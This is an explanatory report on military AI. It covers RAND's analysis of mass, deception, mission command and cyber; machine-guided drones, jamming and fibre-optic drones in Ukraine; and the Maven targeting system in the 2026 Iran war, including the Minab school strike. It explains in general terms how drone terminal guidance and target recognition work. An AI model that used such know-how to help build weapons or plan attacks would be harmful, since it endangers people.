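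Heitzenrater and colleagues think the hiding side may be able to keep up. One of them, Edward Geist, had already suggested in War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) that deception might be AI's "killer app". His "fog of war machine" would coordinate physical and electronic decoys, move troops while satellites were out of view, and generate false radio traffic. It might even reveal some real forces if that made the overall picture more confusing. Armies have done such things before, as when the Allies invented whole formations before D-Day, but their successes often depended on a few talented amateurs, whereas AI could make deception routine.

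Suppose a defender has 20 real missile launchers and 180 decoys, and the attacker's program classifies each one correctly nine times out of ten. It will identify 18 of the launchers but also mistake 18 decoys for launchers, so the attacker will waste half its missiles. If the defender has 1,800 decoys instead, the program will still identify 18 launchers but mistake 180 decoys for launchers. To bring the waste back down to half, the attacker would have to cut the program's error rate on decoys from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Adding decoys helps the defender only if they are cheap and convincing. A decoy that looks right in a photograph may still be recognisable by its heat, its radio signals or the fact that nobody refuels it.

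RAND also gives a mathematical reason to doubt that sensors will overcome hiding. An attacker has to combine reports from several sensors and decide which ones refer to the same object. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports, and with twenty objects each there are about 6 × 10³⁶. This kind of problem is "NP-hard", which means no known method can solve every large case quickly, however powerful the computer.

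This reason is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns finding the exact answer in the worst case, and an attacker may need only a good guess in a typical case. Air traffic and missile-tracking systems routinely match sensor reports without trying every combination. The defender also faces a hard planning problem, since it must keep its deception consistent across every sensor the enemy owns. A stronger argument in the RAND study is that even a superintelligent program can't analyse information it doesn't have, so it couldn't tell a decoy from a launcher if the two looked identical to every available sensor.

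The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* reaches a similar view based on the weaknesses of existing systems. It describes AI's main military use as "find and fool", because machine learning finds objects in clutter better and faster than people do but is also easy to trick. Engineers may fix that weakness, and RAND's assumption more or less requires that they do.

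Deception probably helps defenders on their own territory more than attackers. A country can prepare tunnels, decoys and false radio networks in advance, while an invasion fleet has to cross open water to a limited number of beaches. This would help Taiwan hide truck-mounted missiles from China, and China hide its own launchers from the United States. Deception also weakens the case for numbers, because the square law applies best when both sides can see their targets, although a side with many cheap drones can use some of them as decoys.

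### Who should decide

Heitzenrater and colleagues expect armed forces to keep using mission command, in which senior leaders set the objective and local units decide how to achieve it. They argue that the main constraint on command is information rather than reasoning ability. A company commander may know that a bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that reinforcements will arrive tomorrow. AI can help each make better use of what they know, but it doesn't automatically give either what the other knows.

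The company cannot rely on sending everything to headquarters, because the enemy will jam its radios and attack the network, and every transmission may give away its position. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* makes a related case for smaller, AI-enabled staffs, partly because Chinese cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes threaten large central ones. If communications were secure and fast, the case for centralising decisions would be stronger, particularly for decisions that could start a nuclear war.

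This finding seems to favour states that trust their junior officers. The United States and many of its allies have long taught mission command, though teaching it is easier than practising it when video links tempt senior commanders to direct platoons themselves. Delegation is harder for China. In a separate RAND analysis of whether China will adopt mission command, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) find a tension in Chinese military writings, which recognise that future war will place growing demands on human decision-makers. Delegation would ease those demands, but the Communist Party keeps close political control of the armed forces and has reasons to be wary of officers who act on their own.

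AI might give China a way around this. A party that doesn't trust its captains might trust a program that headquarters had written and tested. Drones running the program could then respond to local conditions without any officer getting more freedom, and decentralised command would no longer favour the states with the most independent officers. But an enemy who learned how the program reacted could exploit it in all the drones at once.

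The RAND argument also leaves open how many local decisions people would make. Scharre's *Hyperwar* describes a possible "singularity" in warfare, in which AI changes tactics so much that humans can't keep up. A unit might then act largely independently of headquarters while its human commander had little control over its machines.

### Cyber attack and defence

In cyber conflict, attackers currently have the advantage because they may need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. AI could help both sides look for flaws. Heitzenrater and colleagues think AI might eventually help defenders more, by writing software with fewer flaws.

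For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Suppose AI then doubles the attacker's chance per flaw to 10 per cent, but also lets the developers remove all but five flaws before release. The attacker's chance of finding at least one falls to 41 per cent. If only one flaw remains, it falls to 10 per cent. Removing flaws can therefore matter more than a large improvement in the attacker's skill.

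Attackers are still likely to benefit first. They can use a new model's hacking ability as soon as they have the model, while defenders have to repair the software, check that the repair hasn't broken anything and install it. Armed forces also keep ships and aircraft for decades, often with old software, and they can't replace all of it whenever a safer version comes out. The AI systems that protect a network also become targets, because an enemy who takes over an AI security monitor may gain access to everything it watches.

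Of the four contests, cyber probably offers the most to the leader in AI, provided that the leader uses its advantage to repair its own software before rivals get similar tools. But a technologically advanced country has more software to repair than a poorer state with few networks, and much of it is run by power companies, hospitals and other private organizations.

### Why the leader in AI might not gain most

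Heitzenrater and colleagues recommend that the United States look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Several of these depend on things other than having the best model. Under the square law, an algorithm that makes every aircraft twice as lethal has the same effect as 41 per cent more aircraft. A state with a third as many aircraft as its rival needs nine times the quality to match it. China's large manufacturing base could therefore offset a considerable American lead in software, if its factories could produce suitable drones and its air force could get them to the battle.

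The report does not imply that China would win, either. The United States could also buy cheaper weapons, and in a war over Taiwan the defenders might gain more from hiding than the attackers would. According to ScienceBlog, the study concludes that the advantage might go to whichever side makes the transition best. For the United States, this would mean accepting the loss of many drones, keeping them simple, and taking deception much more seriously than it has.

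This only partly answers the dominance doctrine. If human intelligence no longer constrains either side, the follower has largely caught up, so the model is little help in judging what a leader could do in the months before that happened. A country whose robots could fight on their own when its rival's could not might have an advantage well above ninefold, though it would still have to build enough robots and find its targets.

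### Has AI caused a revolution in military affairs?

A revolution in military affairs is a new way of organising and fighting, usually made possible by technology, that makes earlier ways obsolete. Soviet theorists developed a version of the idea in the 1980s, when they feared that American sensors and precision weapons would cancel out their advantage in troop numbers. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted the idea and stressed that technology alone was not enough to bring about such a revolution.

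By that standard, AI had not caused a revolution when CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed it in 2024 or earlier. CSET looked for four things: new technology, new military systems that use it, new ways of operating, and changes in organisation. It found rapid but uneven progress in the technology and some early military systems, but little progress in ways of operating or organisation. Neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces around AI. Germany, by comparison, had separated its tanks from foot soldiers to make use of the tanks' speed. CSET expected AI to improve existing methods over the next decade or so, though it allowed for surprises.

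CSET and RAND don't really contradict each other. CSET described what armed forces had done so far, while RAND asks what they would need to do if AI became extremely capable. Both treat organisation as at least as important as technology. CSET's example is the aircraft carrier, which supports RAND's point about numbers at least as well as CSET's point about ideas. The American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers, and CSET says the Americans gained a decisive advantage from how they used theirs. That explanation is too simple, because Japan had already massed six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, and American shipyards later built far more carriers than Japan's could.

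CSET's assessment is also old for such a fast-moving subject. Hegseth has since ordered the Pentagon to become an "'AI-first' warfighting force". Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that the US military can change that much in the near term. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, are more hopeful that cheap drones could help the United States offset a rival's larger numbers, but they too think the Pentagon must become more agile and innovative to benefit. CSET suggested watching for signs of real change, including reliable ways to test military AI on a large scale and new doctrine that shapes how forces train.

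## The war in Ukraine: cheap drones and machine guidance

The war in Ukraine is the largest real test so far of the cheap, numerous aircraft in RAND's model. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022, and both armies now use small drones by the million. AI came later and has a narrower use, mainly guiding a drone over the last stretch of its flight, when its pilot may have lost contact. Accounts of the war often fail to separate the two, and credit AI with what cheap remote-controlled drones had already done.

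### What AI does at the front

The most common strike weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches its live video and flies it into the target. The FPV drone is a typical attritable system, meaning one so cheap that its owner expects to lose many.

Machine guidance adds a small onboard computer to a drone. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flew towards a car and selected it, and a red flash showed that the computer had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the drone followed the moving car by itself. The computer can steer the drone for the last 500 metres of a flight. In general, a program like this finds the same patch of the picture in each new video frame,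 measures how far it has drifted, and steers to correct the error. It needs no radio link, which makes it hard to jam.

Target recognition, a separate task, uses a neural network trained on combat footage to mark shapes that look like tanks, trucks or aircraft, which helps a tired pilot notice them. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, reports that the range of target recognition had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, or 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. Fog, snow, camouflage and inflatable tanks still caused errors.

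Other programs let a drone navigate without GPS, which both sides jam. Cameras track how the ground moves beneath the aircraft, and software works out how far it has flown. Russian jamming crippled the American company Skydio's older X2 drone, whose radio kept to fixed frequencies. The company's newer X10D navigates with six cameras. At first this worked only below 30 metres, because higher up the cameras saw too few distinct features, but Skydio has since raised the limit to 300 metres.

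AI also sorts information. A Ukrainian program called Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian calls, picks out names and places, and puts them on Delta, the army's shared digital map. Its founder says it cuts the human labour involved by 99 per cent. Another program combines reports from about 200,000 civilians, who press a button on their phones when they see a missile or drone, to predict where the weapon is heading. In late September 2026 the defence ministry presented SPECTR, which is designed to predict Russian moves and suggest options to commanders. Several units are testing it, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*.

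These systems rarely find, choose and attack a target without a person. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, but people operated them all by remote control. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) still presented a single combat mission by a ground robot that navigated with AI as a world first. Aircraft are more autonomous. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes the Bumblebee, which can finish an attack on a target its pilot has chosen even after losing contact with the pilot. It is built by a venture that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt backs.

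None of this guidance needs a frontier model. Gupta and Reddie point out in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that Ukraine's drones run networks with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. The drones' onboard chips are roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as the Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip.

### How much of the effect is AI?

Ukraine had no real drone industry in 2022. By CSIS's count it built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said it would make 10 million in 2026, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026). NPR reports that Russia is expected to make more than 7 million but doesn't say who made the estimate. In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis,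 said Ukraine would produce over 7 million FPV drones alone that year. Both men have reasons to choose high numbers, since Zelensky leads one side in the war and Azhnyuk sells drones.

In October 2026, Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute who lives in Ukraine, and others attributed 80 per cent of all casualties to drones. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist, puts the share lower in *America's Drone Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs, at up to 70 per cent in some parts of the front. *Engines of war* cites an estimate by the British institute RUSI that short-range drones account for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. All these figures may somewhat overstate the role of drones, because drones, unlike shells, film their own attacks, and because they often finish off vehicles that mines have already stopped.

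AI can explain only a small part of this, at least in the early years. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of that year's production. Even if each had a 75 per cent chance of hitting its target, compared with 15 per cent for ordinary drones, they would have accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of the hits.

Ukraine then planned to expand its use of AI guidance rapidly. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated that the army wanted it in at least half the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). The article calls this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which looks far too high. If half the drones become three or four times as likely to hit and the total number stays the same, hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5. It is unclear whether Ukraine reached the target.

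### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who want to sell the equipment. The paper calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but the midpoints of its ranges imply a fivefold one. Ukrainian forces also count a strike within a reasonable distance of the target as a hit.

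The benefit of machine guidance depends heavily on which pilots it is compared with. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and that new pilots might manage only 10 per cent. The Christian Science Monitor, which relays his remarks, reports that he predicted a rate of about 80 per cent with AI. On those figures, a new pilot would hit eight times as often with guidance, but an ordinary unit only about twice as often.

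The cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by its chance of hitting. No reliable public figure exists for it, so the table assumes, for illustration, that an ordinary drone costs $500 and a guided one $800.

| Drone | Chance of a hit | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, under heavy jamming | 15% | 6.7 | $3,300 |
| Ordinary, experienced unit | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| Machine-guided | 75% | 1.3 | $1,070 |

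Guidance cuts the cost by about two-thirds in the first comparison but by only about 15 per cent in the second. CSIS's estimate that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine without guidance fits the heavy-jamming case.

Learning to fly an FPV drone by hand takes many hours, but CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to fly a machine-guided one in between half an hour and a day. This shorter training may matter more to Ukraine than the money saved, because Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and keeps losing experienced pilots.

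### Jamming and the answers to it

Ukrainian volunteers began turning first-person-view (FPV) racing drones into weapons in 2022, and units were using them in large numbers by early 2023. Russia copied them, and by that autumn it was probably flying at least as many. Ukraine's numerical advantage in FPV drones therefore lasted about half a year.

Both armies also learned to jam the radio link. A jammer works best at close range, because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. Suppose a pilot is 5 kilometres from his drone and the target carries a jammer as powerful as his transmitter. When the drone is 500 metres from the target, the jammer's signal is (5,000/500)² = 100 times stronger than the pilot's. The link therefore tends to fail just before the drone arrives. Armies once saved jammers for their most valuable equipment, but by 2024 they were putting them in trenches and on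 ordinary vehicles. The Ukrainian official blamed jamming for the fall in hit rates.

Russia responded to jamming with drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds a glass fibre behind it, which carries the video and the pilot's commands as light. Because the link uses no radio, jammers cannot disrupt it and radio detectors cannot pick it up. Russian units introduced these drones in the spring of 2024 and used them heavily that autumn against Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine examined captured drones and began fielding its own around the turn of the year, so Russia had the advantage for roughly nine months.

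The cable also has drawbacks. Its reel takes up weight that could go to explosives, the cable can snag on trees, and the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches. Troops learned to hang nets over supply roads, shoot at incoming drones with shotguns, and sometimes trace the cable back towards the pilot.

Ukraine and Russia developed machine guidance at about the same time. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates a Ukrainian demonstration of machine vision to March 2024. Three months later, in June, Russian developers first showed and tested the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen, though they did not announce series production until May 2025. Ukraine may not have been first, because its developers were trying to match the Lancet-3, a larger Russian drone said to have machine vision.

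| Innovation | Earlier user | Later user | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones in quantity | Ukraine, early 2023 | Russia, autumn 2023 | 6 months |
| Fibre-optic drones | Russia, spring 2024 | Ukraine, around the end of 2024 | 9 months |
| Machine-vision drones (demonstrations) | Ukraine, March 2024 | Russia, June 2024 | 3 months |

According to CSIS, either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, since much of it crashes at the front. Software is harder to copy if its makers encrypt it, as Ukrainian companies do. But many of these companies build on open-source programs that Russian engineers can also download, and both sides use some of the same Chinese parts, so encryption protects only what a company has added.

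Machine guidance also helped pilots hit targets farther away. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot describes a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, which he says he could not have hit without guidance. But an onboard computer does not protect a drone from nets or shotguns, and decoys can fool it. Both armies also hunt the pilots. In November 2026, Ukrainian fighter jets struck a site in Donetsk region where Russian drone operators were based.

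The contest has since spread to larger weapons. In 2026 Ukrainian officers reported machine vision on the Geran-4, a Russian jet-powered attack drone. Ukraine has built gun turrets that aim with computer vision, and its air force claims that they have shot down jet-powered Geran drones. Russia has also made progress against jamming without AI guidance. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate that year despite Ukrainian countermeasures. The researchers attribute the improvement to upgraded satellite equipment.

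### The balance in late 2026

By the end of 2026 Russia had almost stopped gaining ground. Its net gain in November was just under 20 square kilometres, according to AFP's *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*, which analyses data from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the front. Russia's net gains had averaged about 10.5 square kilometres a month since May, compared with hundreds a month in 2024 and 2025. ISW judged on 1 November that Russia had lost the initiative across the front as a whole, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

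Russia may have lost ground over a longer period. Saillofest (2026), in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*, calculates a net Russian loss of about 300 square kilometres from March to November. For this to agree with AFP's average, Russia must have lost around 370 square kilometres in March and April, unless the two calculations treat disputed land differently. They may well, because small Russian groups often slip between Ukrainian positions without controlling the area. Russian soldiers had already infiltrated more than a third of the land that Russia took in November.

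Ukraine has also retaken land. Zelensky claimed that an operation in the south-east that began in January had recovered 875 square kilometres and 37 settlements, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026). Soldiers from one of the regiments involved in a smaller operation in Kharkiv region told reporters that it had recovered 204 square kilometres and 14 villages. Russia still held about 19 per cent of the country, including Crimea and other areas that it or its allies had controlled before 2022.

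Ukraine's General Staff claims that Russia had 68,104 soldiers killed or badly wounded in November 2026, the most in any month of the war and more than twice the figure for November 2025. Fakty ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026) repeats a calculation of 3,424 casualties for each square kilometre captured, which divides the total by Russia's net gain. Dividing by the 196.5 square kilometres that Russian troops captured or secured, before subtracting what Ukraine took back, gives about 350. A belligerent's count of enemy losses deserves the same suspicion as the American pilots' truck claims in Laos. It is also impossible to say which army is wearing out faster without a comparable figure for Ukraine's losses.

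Drones help Ukraine hold the line with few soldiers. Lee told NPR that many parts of the front have fewer than ten Ukrainian soldiers per mile, mostly hiding underground in groups of two to four. They report Russian movements to drone operators further back, who do most of the killing. If the whole front of more than 700 miles were held this thinly, it would need about 7,000 infantry at any one time, plus many more soldiers behind them to fly drones, fire artillery and bring up supplies.

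Drones alone do not explain why Russia's advance stalled in 2026, because both sides already had enormous numbers of them in 2024 and 2025, when Russia was taking hundreds of square kilometres a month. Machine guidance spread in the meantime and may have contributed to the stall. Better Ukrainian tactics, the growth in the number of drones, and the exhaustion of Russia's infantry after years of attacks with heavy losses may also have contributed. No published evidence separates the effects of these factors.

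Russia has responded by bombing cities more heavily. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reports three daytime strikes in a row in an intensifying campaign against Kyiv and other cities. Lee says Russia already uses AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia, and plans to add AI to more of its drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027. He adds that the target recognition still makes many mistakes (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). Holding the front doesn't protect Ukraine's power stations or civilians from these attacks.

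### Revolution or continuity?

An April 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper argues that the changes in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs. The strongest evidence is the "kill zone", a belt 10 to 20 miles wide along the front where drones watch almost everything. Neither side can gather a large force there without the other noticing, and tanks can hardly approach. One Ukrainian group took four hours to walk a kilometre because it had to hide whenever a drone came near. Ukraine has made drone units a separate branch of its armed forces, the kind of organisational change that CSET looked for but did not find in the United States or China. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2025, compared the effect of drones to that of blitzkrieg, but doubted they would dominate for long because defences against them were improving quickly.

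Stephen Biddle, who had argued that technology alone could not explain the Gulf War of 1991, made a similar case about Ukraine in *Back In the Trenches* (Biddle 2023). He accepts that many of the tools are new but says that most of the results are not. Armies adapt to a new weapon by dispersing, digging in and finding countermeasures, so it has much less effect than it would on an unprepared enemy. How well an army uses its equipment often matters more than how modern it is. According to a summary by his institute, SIWPS, the outcomes have looked more like those of the world wars than like a new kind of war.

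The campaigns fought before Biddle wrote fit this argument well. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through a thinly held Russian line near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometres within weeks. In the summer of 2023 it attacked deep, carefully prepared Russian defences in the south with better Western equipment but gained very little. The quality of the defence explains the difference in results better than any new technology.

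CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about drones. Most were small, needed a human pilot and had only local effects, and neither side kept a decisive edge because the other soon caught up. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) suggests that drones may look so powerful because the armies in Ukraine manoeuvre badly. It borrows the historian Jeremy Black's remark that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry".

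Part of Biddle's argument is now out of date. He wrote when both sides had far fewer FPV drones, and a front with fewer than ten soldiers per mile is a bigger change in how armies fight than he described. But his prediction about adaptation has held up, since neither side kept any of the advantages in the table for a full year. The war in 2026 was also still a slow contest over small areas, as in 2023. The two views are therefore largely compatible, because drones have transformed what a soldier near the front can do but have not given either country a way to win quickly.

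If Biddle is right, a well-prepared army should still be able to break through. The Kharkiv operation of 2026 offers a little support, because the Ukrainians imposed a media blackout and used Abrams tanks to deceive the Russians about their plans, according to UA.News' *The Russians have begun using a new Kub-10ME kamikaze drone* (2026). But the operation recovered 204 square kilometres, far less than Ukraine recovered in the same region in 2022. Until an army makes a large breakthrough against dense drones, it will be hard to tell how much of the stalemate is due to the armies' weaknesses and how much to the technology.

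### What other countries can learn

The war offers some encouragement to smaller countries facing a larger neighbour, because cheap drones make it harder to take and hold ground. A state with few soldiers can use factories and programmers to make up for part of the shortage. Many countries could also use machine guidance, since it runs on modest chips and much of the software is free. They would not need a lead in AI to do so, but they could not expect to keep any lead they gained.

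But Ukraine is not a very small state. Before the invasion, it had more than 40 million people, a large pool of engineers and enough territory to retreat into. It also had years to build its drone industry during the war. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Ukraine allocated about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026, more than most small countries spend on their entire armed forces. The average of roughly €3,300 per drone suggests that not all were basic FPV models. Ukraine could not have afforded a war on this scale without foreign money.

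Ukraine also depends on foreign networks. In November 2026, new speed limits on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted the Ukrainian helicopters and jet interceptors that hunt Russian attack drones. Kryzhanivska writes that after three days, all missions that used the service had reportedly failed. A foreign company may be able to ground some of a small state's defences even if that state builds its own drones.

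The war's military conditions have also been unusual. As Bronk explains in Foreign Affairs, neither side has won control of the air, and both lost many of their best armoured units early on. Neither has managed a large offensive combining tanks, infantry and artillery since mid-2023. Small drones work very well against infantry advancing slowly through minefields towards fixed lines. They might achieve much less against an air force free to bomb the drone factories, the pilots and their supply roads. Ukraine has also been able to bring in weapons by land from Poland and Romania throughout the war, whereas an attacker might blockade an island such as Taiwan before the island used up its drones.

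## The Iran war of 2026: AI targeting and the outcome

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was much less even than the war in Ukraine, where the two armies copied each other's drones within months and neither controlled the air. The United States had the world's strongest air force and an AI system that helped it choose targets. Iran had nothing comparable to either. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Nine months later the war was still unresolved, and Iran was attacking more ships than it had in the spring.

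### How the Maven Smart System works

Armed forces use the term kill chain for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, brings most of that sequence into one program.

Maven combines data from more than 150 inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* lists satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications among them. If a headquarters is looking for missile launchers, recognition programs search the images for objects that look like them. Maven then gives the coordinates of each possible target, ranks the targets by importance and suggests a weapon for each. The suggestion depends on how many of each weapon are left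 and how well it has worked against similar targets, according to The Zambian Observer's *Targeting at "Machine Speed"*, which relays a Washington Post report. The same article says the software also assesses the legal grounds for a strike before a person sees the option.

A person still has to approve the strike. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders have traditionally reviewed each target in turn, and Maven is now used after the first intelligence reports and before these reviews. After the strike, the software analyses the result, which helps staff decide whether to hit the target again.

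The role of Anthropic's model Claude is less clear. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes Claude as the component that lets users question Maven in ordinary language. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), also relaying the Post, suggests a larger role, reporting that Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets before the war, with coordinates and an order of importance. Neither account separates Claude's work from that of the other programs, so Claude may have picked out targets itself or only summarised and ranked what the rest of the system had found.

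Trump banned Anthropic's products only hours before the war began and gave agencies six months to remove Claude. In late November, Iran publicly accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude against it, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026).

### From drone video to target lists

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon experiment to help analysts searching drone video frame by frame. Google was the original AI contractor, but it let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. Palantir later took over. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. By mid-2025 more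 than 20,000 people were using the system, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*.

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 soldiers with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. It comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of US Army exercises that began in 2020. Officials have since made similar claims about the war with Iran.

| Task | Before | With AI tools |
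|---|---|---|
| Targeting work (Army exercise) | 2,000 people | 20 people |
| Delivering targeting information (Army exercise) | 12 hours | Under a minute |
| Preparing a list of proposed targets (Iran) | Hours | Several minutes |
| Getting a threat warning to a cockpit (Iran) | 20–30 minutes | 2–3 seconds |

The exercise figures are hard to check. An exercise lasts days and the Iraq war lasted years, and it is unclear whether the 2,000 people in Iraq did only the work that the 20 soldiers repeated. The public accounts also don't report how accurate either group was. Even a tenfold reduction in staff, rather than a hundredfold one, would be large.

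Israel had used similar software for years. Its Gospel system recommended buildings to strike, and Lavender recommended people. Republic World puts Lavender's false-positive rate at 10 per cent. If this means that one in ten of the people it marked was not a militant, a list of 1,000 names would contain about 100 mistakes. Even with fast target selection, the war in Gaza lasted two years before the ceasefire of October 2025.

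### How much of the pace was due to AI?

The American campaign hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Newsmax reports that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on how well Maven had performed, so outsiders have to infer its effect.

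The campaign was fastest on its first day. NDTV counted a little over 2,000 targets in the first six days, which implies about 200 a day after the first day's 1,000. According to a CSIS estimate cited by Newsmax, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Planners also had the longest to prepare for the first day. The United States had been collecting intelligence on Iran for decades, and at least some of the first day's targets had been in its databases for years. Maven helped staff sort and rank this material, but it did not need to find all 1,000 targets overnight.

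Faster planning produces more strikes only if planning limits their number. Suppose a staff can prepare 200 targets a day by hand and 2,000 with Maven, while the available aircraft and missiles can hit 400. Maven then makes planning ten times faster but only doubles the number of strikes, from 200 to 400 a day. If the staff could already prepare 400 targets a day by hand, Maven would add no strikes, though it would free many people for other work.

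The United States also had large stocks of missiles and faced weak opposition in the air after Israel's attacks on Iran's air defences in June 2025. In 1991, with the same advantages but without machine learning, the American-led coalition flew more than 100,000 sorties against Iraq in about six weeks. A large air force can therefore bomb rapidly without AI if it has enough planners. AI probably did more to reduce the number of planners needed, and to replenish the target list as the campaign went on, than to make the opening attack possible.

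The faster cockpit warnings are better evidence of a new capability. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, credits AI with cutting the delay from between 20 and 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour covers 100 to 150 miles during the longer delay, so the crew could fly past the danger before the warning arrived. In three seconds the aircraft covers a quarter of a mile. Conley has an interest in praising his command's tools, but more staff could not have cut the delay to seconds.

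### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Accounts of the death toll differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 dead, including 120 children. The Bloomberg investigation reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

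American officials have acknowledged that outdated intelligence was a cause of the strike. The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Livingstone, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff fed it into Maven, which recommended the school as a target for the first day.

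The role of AI is more contested. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Both accounts may be true, since the software could have worked as intended while its users relied on a check it did not perform. Palantir has since added such a check, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

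The Pentagon had also cut the staff who looked for such mistakes. Hegseth had reduced several civilian-protection teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. If a proper check takes half an hour per target, ten people working 12-hour days could check 1,000 targets in about four days, but one person would need six weeks. A thorough review of the first day's list was therefore feasible, although nobody knows whether it would have caught this error.

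A strike like this can also happen without AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for their intended target and their databases did not show the embassy's new address. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can "speed up that type of error". Even if AI makes no mistakes of its own, it can lead to more wrongful strikes by letting a military attack more targets. If one record in 500 is dangerously out of date, a campaign against 1,000 targets will include about two wrongful strikes, and a campaign against 13,000 will include about 26.

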